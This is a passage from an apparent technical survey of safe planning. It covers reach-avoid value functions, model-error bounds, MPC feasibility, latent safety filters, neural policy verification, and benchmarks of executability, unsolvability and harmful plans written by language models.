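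The robot can discover such effects only by causing them. OHCAM chooses actions for the information they provide, so it may try an action because some of its candidate models predict a bad result. That is acceptable with a soda can, but not with Stern and Juba's medical robots. A designer could let OHCAM explore a hospital only after ruling out the actions that might do lasting harm, which requires knowing something about their effects beforehand.

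## Learned dynamics and learned policies

A learned symbolic model can be wrong about when an action is applicable. This error hardly arises in continuous control, because almost every action is always applicable. For example, a controller for the hospital robot might send the wheel motors a new torque 15 times a second. The motors accept any torque within their limits, whether the robot is in the middle of the hall or about to slide into the wet corridor. Every sequence of such commands is executable, so a designer learns very little from checking executability and needs to check where the commands lead instead.

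Suppose the robot is half a metre from the corridor, heading straight for it, and needs 0.8 metres to stop or turn. It can brake and is still within its limits, but it will enter the corridor whatever it does. This is a trap state, and checking preconditions does not detect it.

### A margin for safe arrival

The backward algorithm for safe reachability works on sets of states, which a computer can't list when positions and speeds vary continuously. Control engineers replace the sets with functions. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is at least 0 when s is within the limits, and let l(s) be at least 0 when s is a goal state. If f(s, a) is the state that follows s under command a, the value of a state is

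V(s) = min{ g(s), max[ l(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) ] }.

This is the reach-avoid recursion from *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, with the signs reversed. It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- maxₐ V(f(s, a)) is the best value the robot can move to next.
- The max with l(s) lets the robot either finish here or carry on.
- The min with g(s) caps the result at the current safety margin, so no later success can make up for a broken limit.

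V(s) is the highest score that any sequence of commands starting from s can achieve. A sequence's score is the smallest value among l in its final state and g in every state it visits. The goal is safely reachable from s exactly when V(s) ≥ 0. Because g also applies to the final state, the formula rules out the lift plan with 4 units.

For the battery version of the robot, let g be b − 1 outside the corridor and −1 inside it, and let l be 10 at the ward and −10 elsewhere. Then V at the dock is −1 with 4 battery units, 0 with 5 and 1 with 6. The sign of V agrees with the backward algorithm, and a positive value is the number of units the robot has to spare.

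The recursion for staying safe leaves out the goal:

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

If the robot can wait without using its battery, this gives the dock with 4 units a value of 3, since the robot can stay there forever with 3 units more than it needs. The reach-avoid value is still −1.

The reach-avoid equation can have more than one solution for V. At the dock with 4 units, any number from −1 to 3 satisfies it when the wait action is available. The smallest solution is the right one, as in the discrete algorithm, but a learning program might settle on 3 and predict a delivery that can't happen safely. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for the probability of a safe arrival.

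A common remedy is a discount factor γ below 1, which acts like a probability that the run continues:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{l(s), g(s)} + γ min{ g(s), max[ l(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) ] }.

This equation has only one solution, which is conservative because the discounted set of winning states is always contained in the true set. Under mild conditions, the discounted set approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. On the landing with 3 units, where 2 are enough, V is −0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.89 for γ = 0.99.

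Discounting the staying-safe recursion in the same way can make it too optimistic. For example, a car may be 1 metre from a wall and certain to hit it at the next step, ending with a margin of −0.1. With γ = 0.9, its value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.01, so the car counts as safe.

Even the cautious guarantee holds only for the exact solution. When *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* used a neural network to approximate V, the network sometimes predicted a safe arrival that the learned policy didn't achieve. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game. For the cars, running the policy forward in an accurate simulator before relying on it reduced the rate to 0, but this check isn't available when the dynamics are also learned.

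### How prediction errors build up

Let f̂ be a learned model that is wrong by at most ε in one step. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics f, meaning that two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart after the same command. If eₖ is the distance between the real state sₖ and the predicted state ŝₖ, then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ |f(sₖ, aₖ) − f(ŝₖ, aₖ)| + |f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f̂(ŝₖ, aₖ)| ≤ L eₖ + ε.

Starting from e₀ = 0 and adding up the terms gives

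eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or nε if L = 1. For ε = 0.02 the bounds are:

| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3.73 |

A learned model's prediction error levels off if the dynamics pull nearby states together. If they push states apart, a model accurate to 2 centimetres at each step may be off by more than half a metre after ten steps. These are worst cases, and the real error may be much smaller.

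A planner can allow for the error by tightening the limits. If g is the distance to the nearest forbidden place, the planner requires g(ŝₖ) to be at least the bound on eₖ, and it shrinks the goal in the same way. With half a metre of clearance on each side and L = 1.2, a nine-step plan passes because the bound is 0.42, but a ten-step plan does not. *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025) tightens its limits with a margin that follows η(t+1) = m·η(t) + 2w, the same recursion with different constants.

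All this requires an error bound ε that holds in every state the plan passes through. A low average error on test data doesn't provide such a bound, and a network's error can be much larger in situations missing from its training data.

### Planning again at every step

Model predictive control (MPC) keeps errors from building up by replanning after each step. The controller finds a plan for the next N steps, carries out only its first command, measures the new state and repeats. But the next planning problem may have no solution, which is how the hospital robot can get stuck on the landing when it checks only one move ahead.

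A controller is recursively feasible if, whenever its planning problem is solvable at one step, it is also solvable at the next. Designers usually ensure this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of permitted states in which some known controller can keep the system indefinitely. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual argument. Suppose the current plan is a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁. After a₀, the remaining commands still lead to the terminal set, and the known controller supplies one more command that keeps the system there. Together, these commands solve the next problem.

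The argument assumes that a₀ led where the model predicted. With model error, the shifted plan starts from a slightly different state and may break a limit. Several methods make room for this:

- *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) plans within limits shrunk by ε, so that a small deviation leaves the next problem solvable.
- *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) replaces the planner with a neural network and uses tightened limits to prove that the original planning problem stays solvable as long as the network's commands are close enough to the planner's.
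- *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires a plan to respect the limits under every model still consistent with the data. New data only remove models, so an acceptable plan stays acceptable.
- *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) guarantees recursive feasibility with probability at least 1 − β − δₕ, where β and δₕ bound the chances that it has misjudged the distribution and the range of the disturbances.

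Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the real system that the planner can't check using only its model. The third method, for example, is safe only if the true dynamics are among the models it started with.

Recursive feasibility also doesn't guarantee that the system reaches its goal. Suppose the hospital robot can wait, has 5 units at the dock and plans five steps ahead. The trip takes four moves, so "wait, hall, lift, landing, ward" is a safe plan. After waiting, the robot is in the same state and can choose the same plan again. If it keeps doing so, it never leaves the dock, even though its planning problem always has a solution and every plan ends at the ward.

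A designer can rule this out by shortening the horizon by one after each step or by proving that some measure of distance to the goal keeps falling. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) proves separately that, under its controller, the problem stays solvable, the state stays within the limits, and the system converges to its target.

### Safety filters in learned world models

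Some limits are hard to write as a formula. A person can see from a photograph that a robot has spilled a bag of sweets, but a function of joint angles and bag positions that says so would be very difficult to design. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore compute reachability inside a world model. This is a neural network that compresses camera images and other readings into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state for a given command. Their method has four parts:

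1. Train the world model on recorded runs, including some failures.
2. Train a classifier on labelled images to tell failed latent states from the rest. Its output serves as the safety margin g.
3. Use reinforcement learning to solve the discounted staying-safe recursion, with the world model supplying the next states. This gives a value V and a safety policy.
4. During operation, predict the latent state that a proposed command leads to. If V there is above a threshold, let the command through. Otherwise, use the safety policy's command.

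In theory a threshold of 0 would do, but Nakamura and colleagues use 0.3 or 0.4 to leave room for numerical errors and delays.

They first tested the filter on a simulated car for which they could compute the right answer. Using images, it classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a similar learner given the true state. In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. On one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, so the recursion had found trap states that the classifier missed.

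On a real arm, the world model learned from 1,300 runs with an open bag of Skittles, 150 of which ended in a spill. A policy trained to pick up the bag by the wrong end spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed with two of three M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the network recognised the new bags as similar but had no training data on how they move.

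They conclude that even a perfect solution of the recursion would assure safety only relative to the training data and the learned model. Their implementation has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and V may all contain errors. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the design to a walking humanoid, and *AnySafe* (2025) lets users change the limit during operation.

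Formal verification can remove some of these errors. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) verifies a learned certificate, but it does so using a network that approximates the system's behavior under its backup policy. The proof therefore applies to the real system only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

### Unfamiliar states

A world model can be badly wrong about situations it has never seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model of a car, trained without data on entering one of two forbidden areas. The model predicted that a car entering that area would jump to a safe place in a single step. A safety filter trained on such predictions learns that the area is harmless.

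UNISafe treats unfamiliar states as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement, u. If u exceeds a threshold, the safety margin becomes negative, and the recursion then rules out states that lead there as well as states that lead to known failures. UNISafe sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out familiar runs to limit how often familiar transitions exceed the threshold.

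They tested it on 1,000 starting positions in a simulation where an arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the earlier filter, but it intervened five times as often and left more tasks unfinished. The conformal guarantee concerns false alarms on familiar transitions. It doesn't bound how many unfamiliar ones go undetected, and it doesn't cover the filter as a whole, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge.

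Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a simulated car in a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and the car crashed with UNISafe switched on. The paper's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction and scores each command by the lowest V within that radius. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

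In a simulated robot-arm task with deliberate mismatches between model and observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate. Their theorem implies that, with the settings from that task, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 30% of a run's steps plus 17 more, with 95% probability. In a run of 100 steps, that allows 47. They state that the method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

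### What the latent state leaves out

A robot facing two unmarked doors had no safe move because it couldn't tell two situations apart. A safety filter can have the same problem even when the camera image shows the difference, because the world model may discard that information. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a maze where a block appears in a random place. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter that used the world model's latent state couldn't tell the two scenes apart in any pair.

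They compared three filters, each with a threshold meant to let through at most 2% of unsafe actions:

| Source of the latent state | Safe actions refused | Block collisions let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three let through about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but most unsafe actions were collisions with walls, so the average hid the poor results for the block. The planner without a filter also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but it hit a wall or the block in nearly half of all episodes, compared with 7% for the separate network. The 2% guarantee assumes that new actions resemble the random ones used to set the threshold, and a planner's actions may not. The results come from one maze and one world model.

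A filter that blocks too many actions can make a safely reachable goal unreachable in practice. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) found that the earlier latent filter prevented spills but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. A version that adjusts commands smoothly, instead of switching abruptly to the safety policy, raised safe task completion from 38% to 80%.

### Proving that a neural policy avoids unsafe states

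A filter corrects a policy while it runs, but a designer may want to prove beforehand that the policy needs no correction. The simplest proofs cover one decision at a time. For example, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes checking that a robot never chooses "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. Such checks don't cover what happens after the decision, so a policy that passes them can still reach a trap state.

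Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, check whole runs instead. Their method needs a discrete model of the actions, which it takes as correct, and a network that chooses an action in each state. It works as follows:

1. Choose some conditions, such as "at least 3 units of battery", and group together all states that agree on them.
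2. Draw an arrow from one group to another if the network's choice in at least one state of the first group can lead to the second. A constraint solver decides this from the network's weights and the action model.
3. If no path of arrows leads from a start state's group to one with an unsafe state, the policy is safe.
4. Otherwise, check whether the path corresponds to a real run. If it doesn't, add conditions that split the groups and repeat.

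Step 3 is sound because every real run follows the arrows. Grouping states may add paths that no real run takes, so step 4 is needed. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated step 4, and its method was the only one in the paper's experiments that proved any policy safe.

Executability matters again here because a network may select an inapplicable action. In early versions of the method, execution ended at that point, so a policy could be safe because it stalled. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, add an applicability filter, which selects the network's highest-scoring applicable action. Execution then ends early only if no action is applicable.

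One policy for the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, was safe without the filter and unsafe with it. The same can happen to the hospital robot if it has no wait action. Suppose it is at the dock with 4 units and its network always ranks driving straight to the ward highest, although that move is impossible. Without the filter, the robot never moves and the policy is safe. With the filter, it has to keep making possible moves, and every such run from this trap state eventually breaks a limit. The correct verdict depends on whether the real controller ignores an impossible command or picks another action, so the proof has to match the controller.

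The filter also makes verification harder, because the solver must account for which other actions are applicable in each state. For one small network that stacks four blocks, a direct encoding took 8,550 seconds, Vinzent and Hoffmann's improved encoding took 17 seconds, and the older method without a filter took 5 seconds. With six blocks and the largest network, the improved encoding ran out of time or memory.

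Vinzent and Hoffmann call their definition of safety "reach-avoid", but it is weaker than the recursion above because it doesn't require a run to reach the goal. A policy is unsafe if some run reaches an unsafe state before the goal, and safe otherwise. A robot that always waits at the dock is therefore safe, and so is one that drives back and forth forever without using its battery. The applicability filter doesn't prevent either behavior, because all of these actions are applicable.

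The probabilistic version has the same limitation. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state. For the waiting robot, that probability is 0, which is the best possible score.

Proving arrival takes a different kind of argument, because grouping can create extra paths that never reach the goal. If the only condition is "at the ward", all other states form one group with an arrow to itself, so the designer can't use the arrows alone to rule out that the robot circles forever. The designer also needs a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever, such as the number of moves left to the ward.

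## Plans written by language models

An applicability filter stops a neural policy from choosing an action whose preconditions are false. A language model that writes a whole plan as text usually has no such filter. It reads a description of the actions, the start state and the goal, then lists the steps. Any of those steps may be inapplicable. A plan that fails can look as sensible as one that works, so researchers check plans with a validator or a simulator.

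Early tests already showed that counting solved tasks does not measure how far the failed plans got. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine language models 93 PDDL problems. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking each solved 63.4% of them, but their execution fidelity, the share of planned actions that ran, was 73.4% for o1 and 51.1% for Claude. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) mentions other early benchmarks in which "action executability" is a question type separate from writing plans.

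### Executable and successful plans

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports executability and success as separate rates. Each of its 50 tasks has a PDDL model that is hidden from the language models. They are given a plain-English description of the objects, the initial state, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. In the offline part of the study, they must return either a complete plan or the word "unsolvable", and VAL checks any plan against the PDDL model.

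Three of the five domains are classics: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms with two grippers, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The other two, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds, are new. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks have between 2 and 63 actions.

The language models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite from Google. These older models don't reason at length before answering. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how newer reasoning models would perform.

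The study has 1,800 episodes, of which 1,200 are offline. A plan for a solvable task counts as successful if it is valid. This is a selection of the offline results on the 40 solvable tasks:

| Model and prompt | Executable | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step first | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to sketch subgoals first | 65.0% | 65.0% |
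| Flash-Lite, asked directly | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Flash-Lite, told to think step by step first | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly | 12.5% | 12.5% |

GPT-4o had the best result in the study (top row), with 31 of its 32 executable plans reaching the goal. Flash-Lite, asked directly, wrote 18 executable plans, of which 10 reached the goal. When it was told to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), it wrote only 11 executable plans, but 9 of them reached the goal. Executability alone therefore makes this prompt look more harmful than it was.

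Plans with an inapplicable action account for 89% of the offline failures on solvable tasks. Under each prompting method, only 2.5% to 9% of plans were executable but missed the goal. So when one of these models wrote a fully executable plan, the plan usually reached the goal, even though the definitions allow an executable plan to miss it.

In the hospital domain, the preconditions include a patient's isolation requirements, so an inapplicable action may be impossible or merely forbidden. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues accept this ambiguity and treat every inapplicable action as potentially "unsafe, illegal or physically impossible".

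With 40 tasks, the study can detect only large effects. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o solved nine tasks it had failed without the prompt and failed one it had solved, but no difference between prompting methods is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. Success rates ranged from 17% to 61% across models, averaged over prompts, and from 28% to 48% across prompts, averaged over models.

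### Acting one step at a time

In the other 600 episodes, the language model calls tools that either inspect the world or change it. An inapplicable action ends the episode.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this setting is never harder than the offline one, provided the agent has enough calls. An agent can recover the whole task description with four inspection calls, write a plan as the offline model would, and then carry it out, so its run is valid whenever the offline plan is. Every successful offline plan in the study was short enough for the agent's call budget.

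The agents did much worse anyway. GPT-4o's best success rate fell from 77.5% to 40.0%, and the other models' best rates also fell. Inapplicable actions caused 84% of the failures. The agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure.

Rare inspection can't be the whole explanation, because the offline models never inspect anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan. That seems plausible, but the study doesn't test it. One test would be to make an agent write out a plan before its first action.

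These episodes also show that an agent can score well on executability without acting. In one design, a second call to the same model serves as a critic that reviews each proposed action and can reject it. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the critic raised executability from 20.0% to 30.0% and lowered success from 7.5% to zero. Each rejected proposal used up a call, and an agent that runs out of calls before doing anything has performed the empty plan, which is executable. Across the four models, 15% of the episodes with a critic ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without one.

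### Success after a rejected call

Many software tools return an error message after a bad call and wait for the next call, so an agent can reach its goal through a sequence of calls that was not executable as a whole. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

They call a tool call executable if the tool exists, its arguments have the right form, its preconditions hold, and any earlier result it refers to is available. A prefix is the first k calls of a run, and it is executable if all k calls are. For a run of T calls, they define:

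- **first-error depth**: the position of the first call that is not executable, or T + 1 if there is none;
- **trajectory executability rate**: the share of runs in which every call is executable;
- **recovery rate**: among runs with at least one bad call, the share that still reach the goal.

In their example, an agent has to delete a contact. It first passes the phone number where the tool expects the contact's stored identifier, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact, so the task succeeds, even though the first-error depth is 1 and the run lowers the trajectory executability rate.

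The delivery robot could also recover from a rejected command. Suppose it is at the dock with 5 units of battery and gets the command to drive straight to the ward. If its controller rejects the command without using any battery, the robot can still take the lift route and arrive safely.

Every run either has a bad call or doesn't, which gives a simple identity. Let q be the trajectory executability rate, s the success rate of the fully executable runs, and r the recovery rate. Then

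Pr(success) = qs + (1 − q)r.

Two agents can thus have the same success rate for opposite reasons, one because its calls are almost all executable and the other because it recovers well. In the most extreme case in the study, an agent based on Llama 4 Maverick made no bad call in only 10 of 200 runs. All 10 succeeded, and so did 138 of the other 190, so

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 ≈ 0.74.

More than nine in ten of its successes came after a bad call.

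Rezaeian and colleagues compared four ways of running an agent. The table gives their results for GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark for sequences of function calls. The values of s follow from the identity.

| Method | q | s | r | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose each call in turn | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Write a plan, but don't have to follow it | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
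| Follow an unchecked plan | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Follow a plan that a language model has checked | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The bottom two methods have the same success rate, but 94% of runs with a checked plan were fully executable, compared with 47% of runs with an unchecked plan. The first call was bad in 23% of the runs with an unchecked plan.

GPT-5.4 recovered from bad calls far more often when it followed an unchecked plan than when it chose each call in turn. With an unchecked plan, about 93 of the 106 runs that had a bad call succeeded, compared with none of the 61 such runs when it chose each call in turn. The bad calls must have been of a different kind, or the agent must have responded to them differently. These metrics don't show which, though Rezaeian and colleagues also describe a way to label the cause of each first error.

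On ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which the agent's calls change a simulated device, GPT-5.4 with an unchecked plan succeeded in 73% of the runs with a bad call and, by the identity, in about 65% of the runs without one. The two groups contain different tasks, and those in the group with bad calls may be easier, so the difference doesn't show that bad calls help.

In BFCL, the agent often reached its goal in runs that weren't fully executable. The opposite pattern appears in τ³-bench, where the agent handles airline and retail customers. Between 93% and 95% of GPT-5.4's runs were fully executable under the four methods, but only 43% to 51% achieved what the customer needed. The advantage of the checked plan also disappeared in this benchmark.

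A recovery counts as a success only because the rejected call did no damage. If a rejected command used 1 unit of battery, as a failed attempt to enter the unreliable lift did, one bad command would take the robot at the dock from 5 units to 4, a trap state. Accepted calls can also do harm, and Rezaeian and colleagues point out that executability does not guarantee safety or privacy.

### Recognising that no plan exists

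The ten unsolvable tasks in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues test whether a language model can tell if a plan exists, and the correct answer to each is "unsolvable". Most are solvable tasks with a small change, such as removing the only truck in the destination city or asking for a tower whose blocks rest on each other in a circle.

The language models correctly declared an unsolvable task unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. Of the 22 correct answers offline, 13 were for one task in which neither gripper could ever pick up a ball. Almost all the models' errors about solvability were failures to recognize unsolvable tasks, since they declared a solvable task unsolvable in only 1 of 1,440 episodes.

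Writing a plan doesn't prepare a model to recognize that a task is unsolvable, because one failed plan doesn't rule out the others. The model has to find an argument that covers every possible plan, such as "no truck can ever get to that city". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two better planners, gave 27 of the 32 correct answers, but they also missed most of the unsolvable tasks.

Newer models do better on a different set of tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, made 400 requests impossible in four ways and measured how often each model refused. Three of their twelve models were:

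| Reason the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constraints contradict each other | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Information is missing | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| A necessary tool is missing | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| A necessary image is unavailable | 89% | 16% | 53% |

A language model did the scoring in this benchmark, and the tasks have no formal model. Many of the obstacles are also visible in the request, whereas the missing truck matters only once the model works out the route. The improvement over 8.9% is probably real, but the two sets of tasks are too different to say how large it is. The differences between columns are more informative, since a model that reliably notices one kind of obstacle may miss another most of the time.

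### Questions about applicability and reachability

Another way to compare the two abilities is to test each with direct questions. *ACPBench* (2024) is a set of yes/no and multiple-choice questions about planning problems. Some concern single steps, such as whether an action is applicable, and others concern everything that could happen from a given state, such as whether a fact can ever become true. A later version, *ACPBench Hard*, requires open-ended answers.

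Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran three families of open-weight models on the later version, which has 130 questions of each type. These are some of the scores for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Question type | Thinking step by step | Given a full account of what is reachable | Writing a program to work that out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a given plan | 93.1% | 94.6% | 55.4% |
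| Predicting the next state | 76.2% | 74.6% | 13.1% |
| Applicable actions | 39.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| Reachable facts | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Reachable actions | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

An action is reachable if the agent can ever get to a state where it is applicable.

The model checked given plans very well but did worse on applicable actions than on reachable facts, so questions about executability were not always easier than questions about reachability. The format explains part of this. Answering an open question about applicability requires listing the actions, and omitting one makes the answer wrong. On average, yes/no versions raised accuracy from about 16% to 82% for applicable actions and from 3% to 63% for reachable actions. Guessing gives 50% on yes/no questions, so 63% is not impressive.

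Huang and colleagues therefore fitted statistical models to all the answers. The best fit has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂. If a question has difficulties b₁ and b₂, the probability of a right answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a model can't make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other. The first ability mostly matters for applicability, next states and checking plans. The second matters most for reachability and for landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability and left the second almost unchanged.

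The two right-hand columns of the table suggest why. Giving the model a full list of reachable states raised its score on reachable facts by 13 points. When the model had to write a program to produce that list, its score fell, usually because the program described the problem wrongly and so searched the wrong set of states. The program's search was right in 325 cases across all question types, and every answer in those cases was right too. The model had more trouble producing the list than using it, but it still got 30% of the questions about reachable facts wrong when it was given the full list.

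The largest models in the study have 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones may behave differently. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and stronger models on related questions about Petri nets. In a Petri net, places hold tokens, and a transition can fire only if its input places hold enough of them, much as an action can be executed only if its preconditions are met. The questions include how many states are reachable within k steps, whether a transition can ever fire, and whether the net can reach a state where no transition can fire.

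On the hardest level, where guessing gives about 25%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium reasoning effort and 77.8% at the highest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 58.1% to 71.7%. Longer reasoning therefore helps the strongest models a great deal with questions about whole state spaces. These scores don't refute the result for smaller models, because the questions are different and the scores average over several question types, but they make it unsafe to assume that language models in general can't learn to work out reachability.

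### Valid plans that cause harm

Unlike these tests, DESPITE, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues with the danger counter, distinguishes harmful plans from harmless ones. It has 12,279 tasks based on household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and US hospital records of injuries. A language model wrote the tasks, and planning programs confirmed that each one has both a safe plan and an unsafe plan that reaches the goal. Human reviewers then rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks.

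The prompt includes facts such as "a child is near the table" but doesn't specify which actions count as dangerous, so DESPITE tests whether a model can infer unstated limits. A model that scores badly might still respect those limits if told about them.

Zhang and colleagues use four measures:

- **feasibility**, F: the share of tasks for which the plan is valid;
- **safety**, S: the share for which the plan is valid and triggers no danger;
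- **safety precision**, SP = S/F: the share of valid plans that are safe;
- **safety intention**, SI: the share of plans that trigger no danger in a relaxed run.

In the relaxed run, the evaluation program makes any false preconditions of an action true, then applies the action's effects as usual. It skips actions that the task doesn't define. Suppose a language model's plan moves the delivery robot from the dock to the hall and then from the lift to the landing, but omits the step of entering the lift. The plan is not executable, so it counts as neither feasible nor safe. The relaxed run puts the robot in the lift and continues to the ward without triggering any danger, so the plan counts towards SI.

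The 23 language models were tested on a subset of 1,044 tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because they were difficult for a panel of seven models, so the scores don't represent performance on DESPITE as a whole. The right-hand column of this selection is for comparison with S. All figures are percentages.

| Model | F | S | SP | SI | F × SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
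| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 99.3 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5 | 21.6 | 41.2 | 52.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.2 | 16.8 | 31.5 | 47.2 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 0.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner. It failed to write a valid plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. The exact figure is 28.3% in the abstract and 28.7% in the body, and the larger figure seems to include the 0.4% of plans that failed.

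The top three rows are the clearest evidence in the study. Nearly all of these models' plans were valid, but the share of valid plans that were safe ranged from 57% to 81%, a difference that checking only validity would have missed.

### What makes a plan unsafe

Among the 18 open-weight models, planning improved with size much faster than safety did. For each tenfold increase in parameters, F rose by 26.8 percentage points, S by 12.0 and SI by 4.5. Turning on thinking raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's feasibility from 51.4% to 99.3% and its safety from 19.0% to 56.3%, but made Qwen3-Next-80B worse at both. Three proprietary reasoning models had an SI above 70%, well above all the others, but their developers don't publish enough about the training to show why.

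Long plans mainly lowered feasibility. Safety fell more in tasks where the safe plan needed extra steps, and in tasks where the danger was a breach of privacy or manners, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service instead of waiting. The privacy and manners tasks had shorter plans on average than those with physical dangers (4.3 actions versus 5.2), but even GPT-5 with high reasoning effort was safe in only 63.5% of them, compared with 86.9% of the physical ones.

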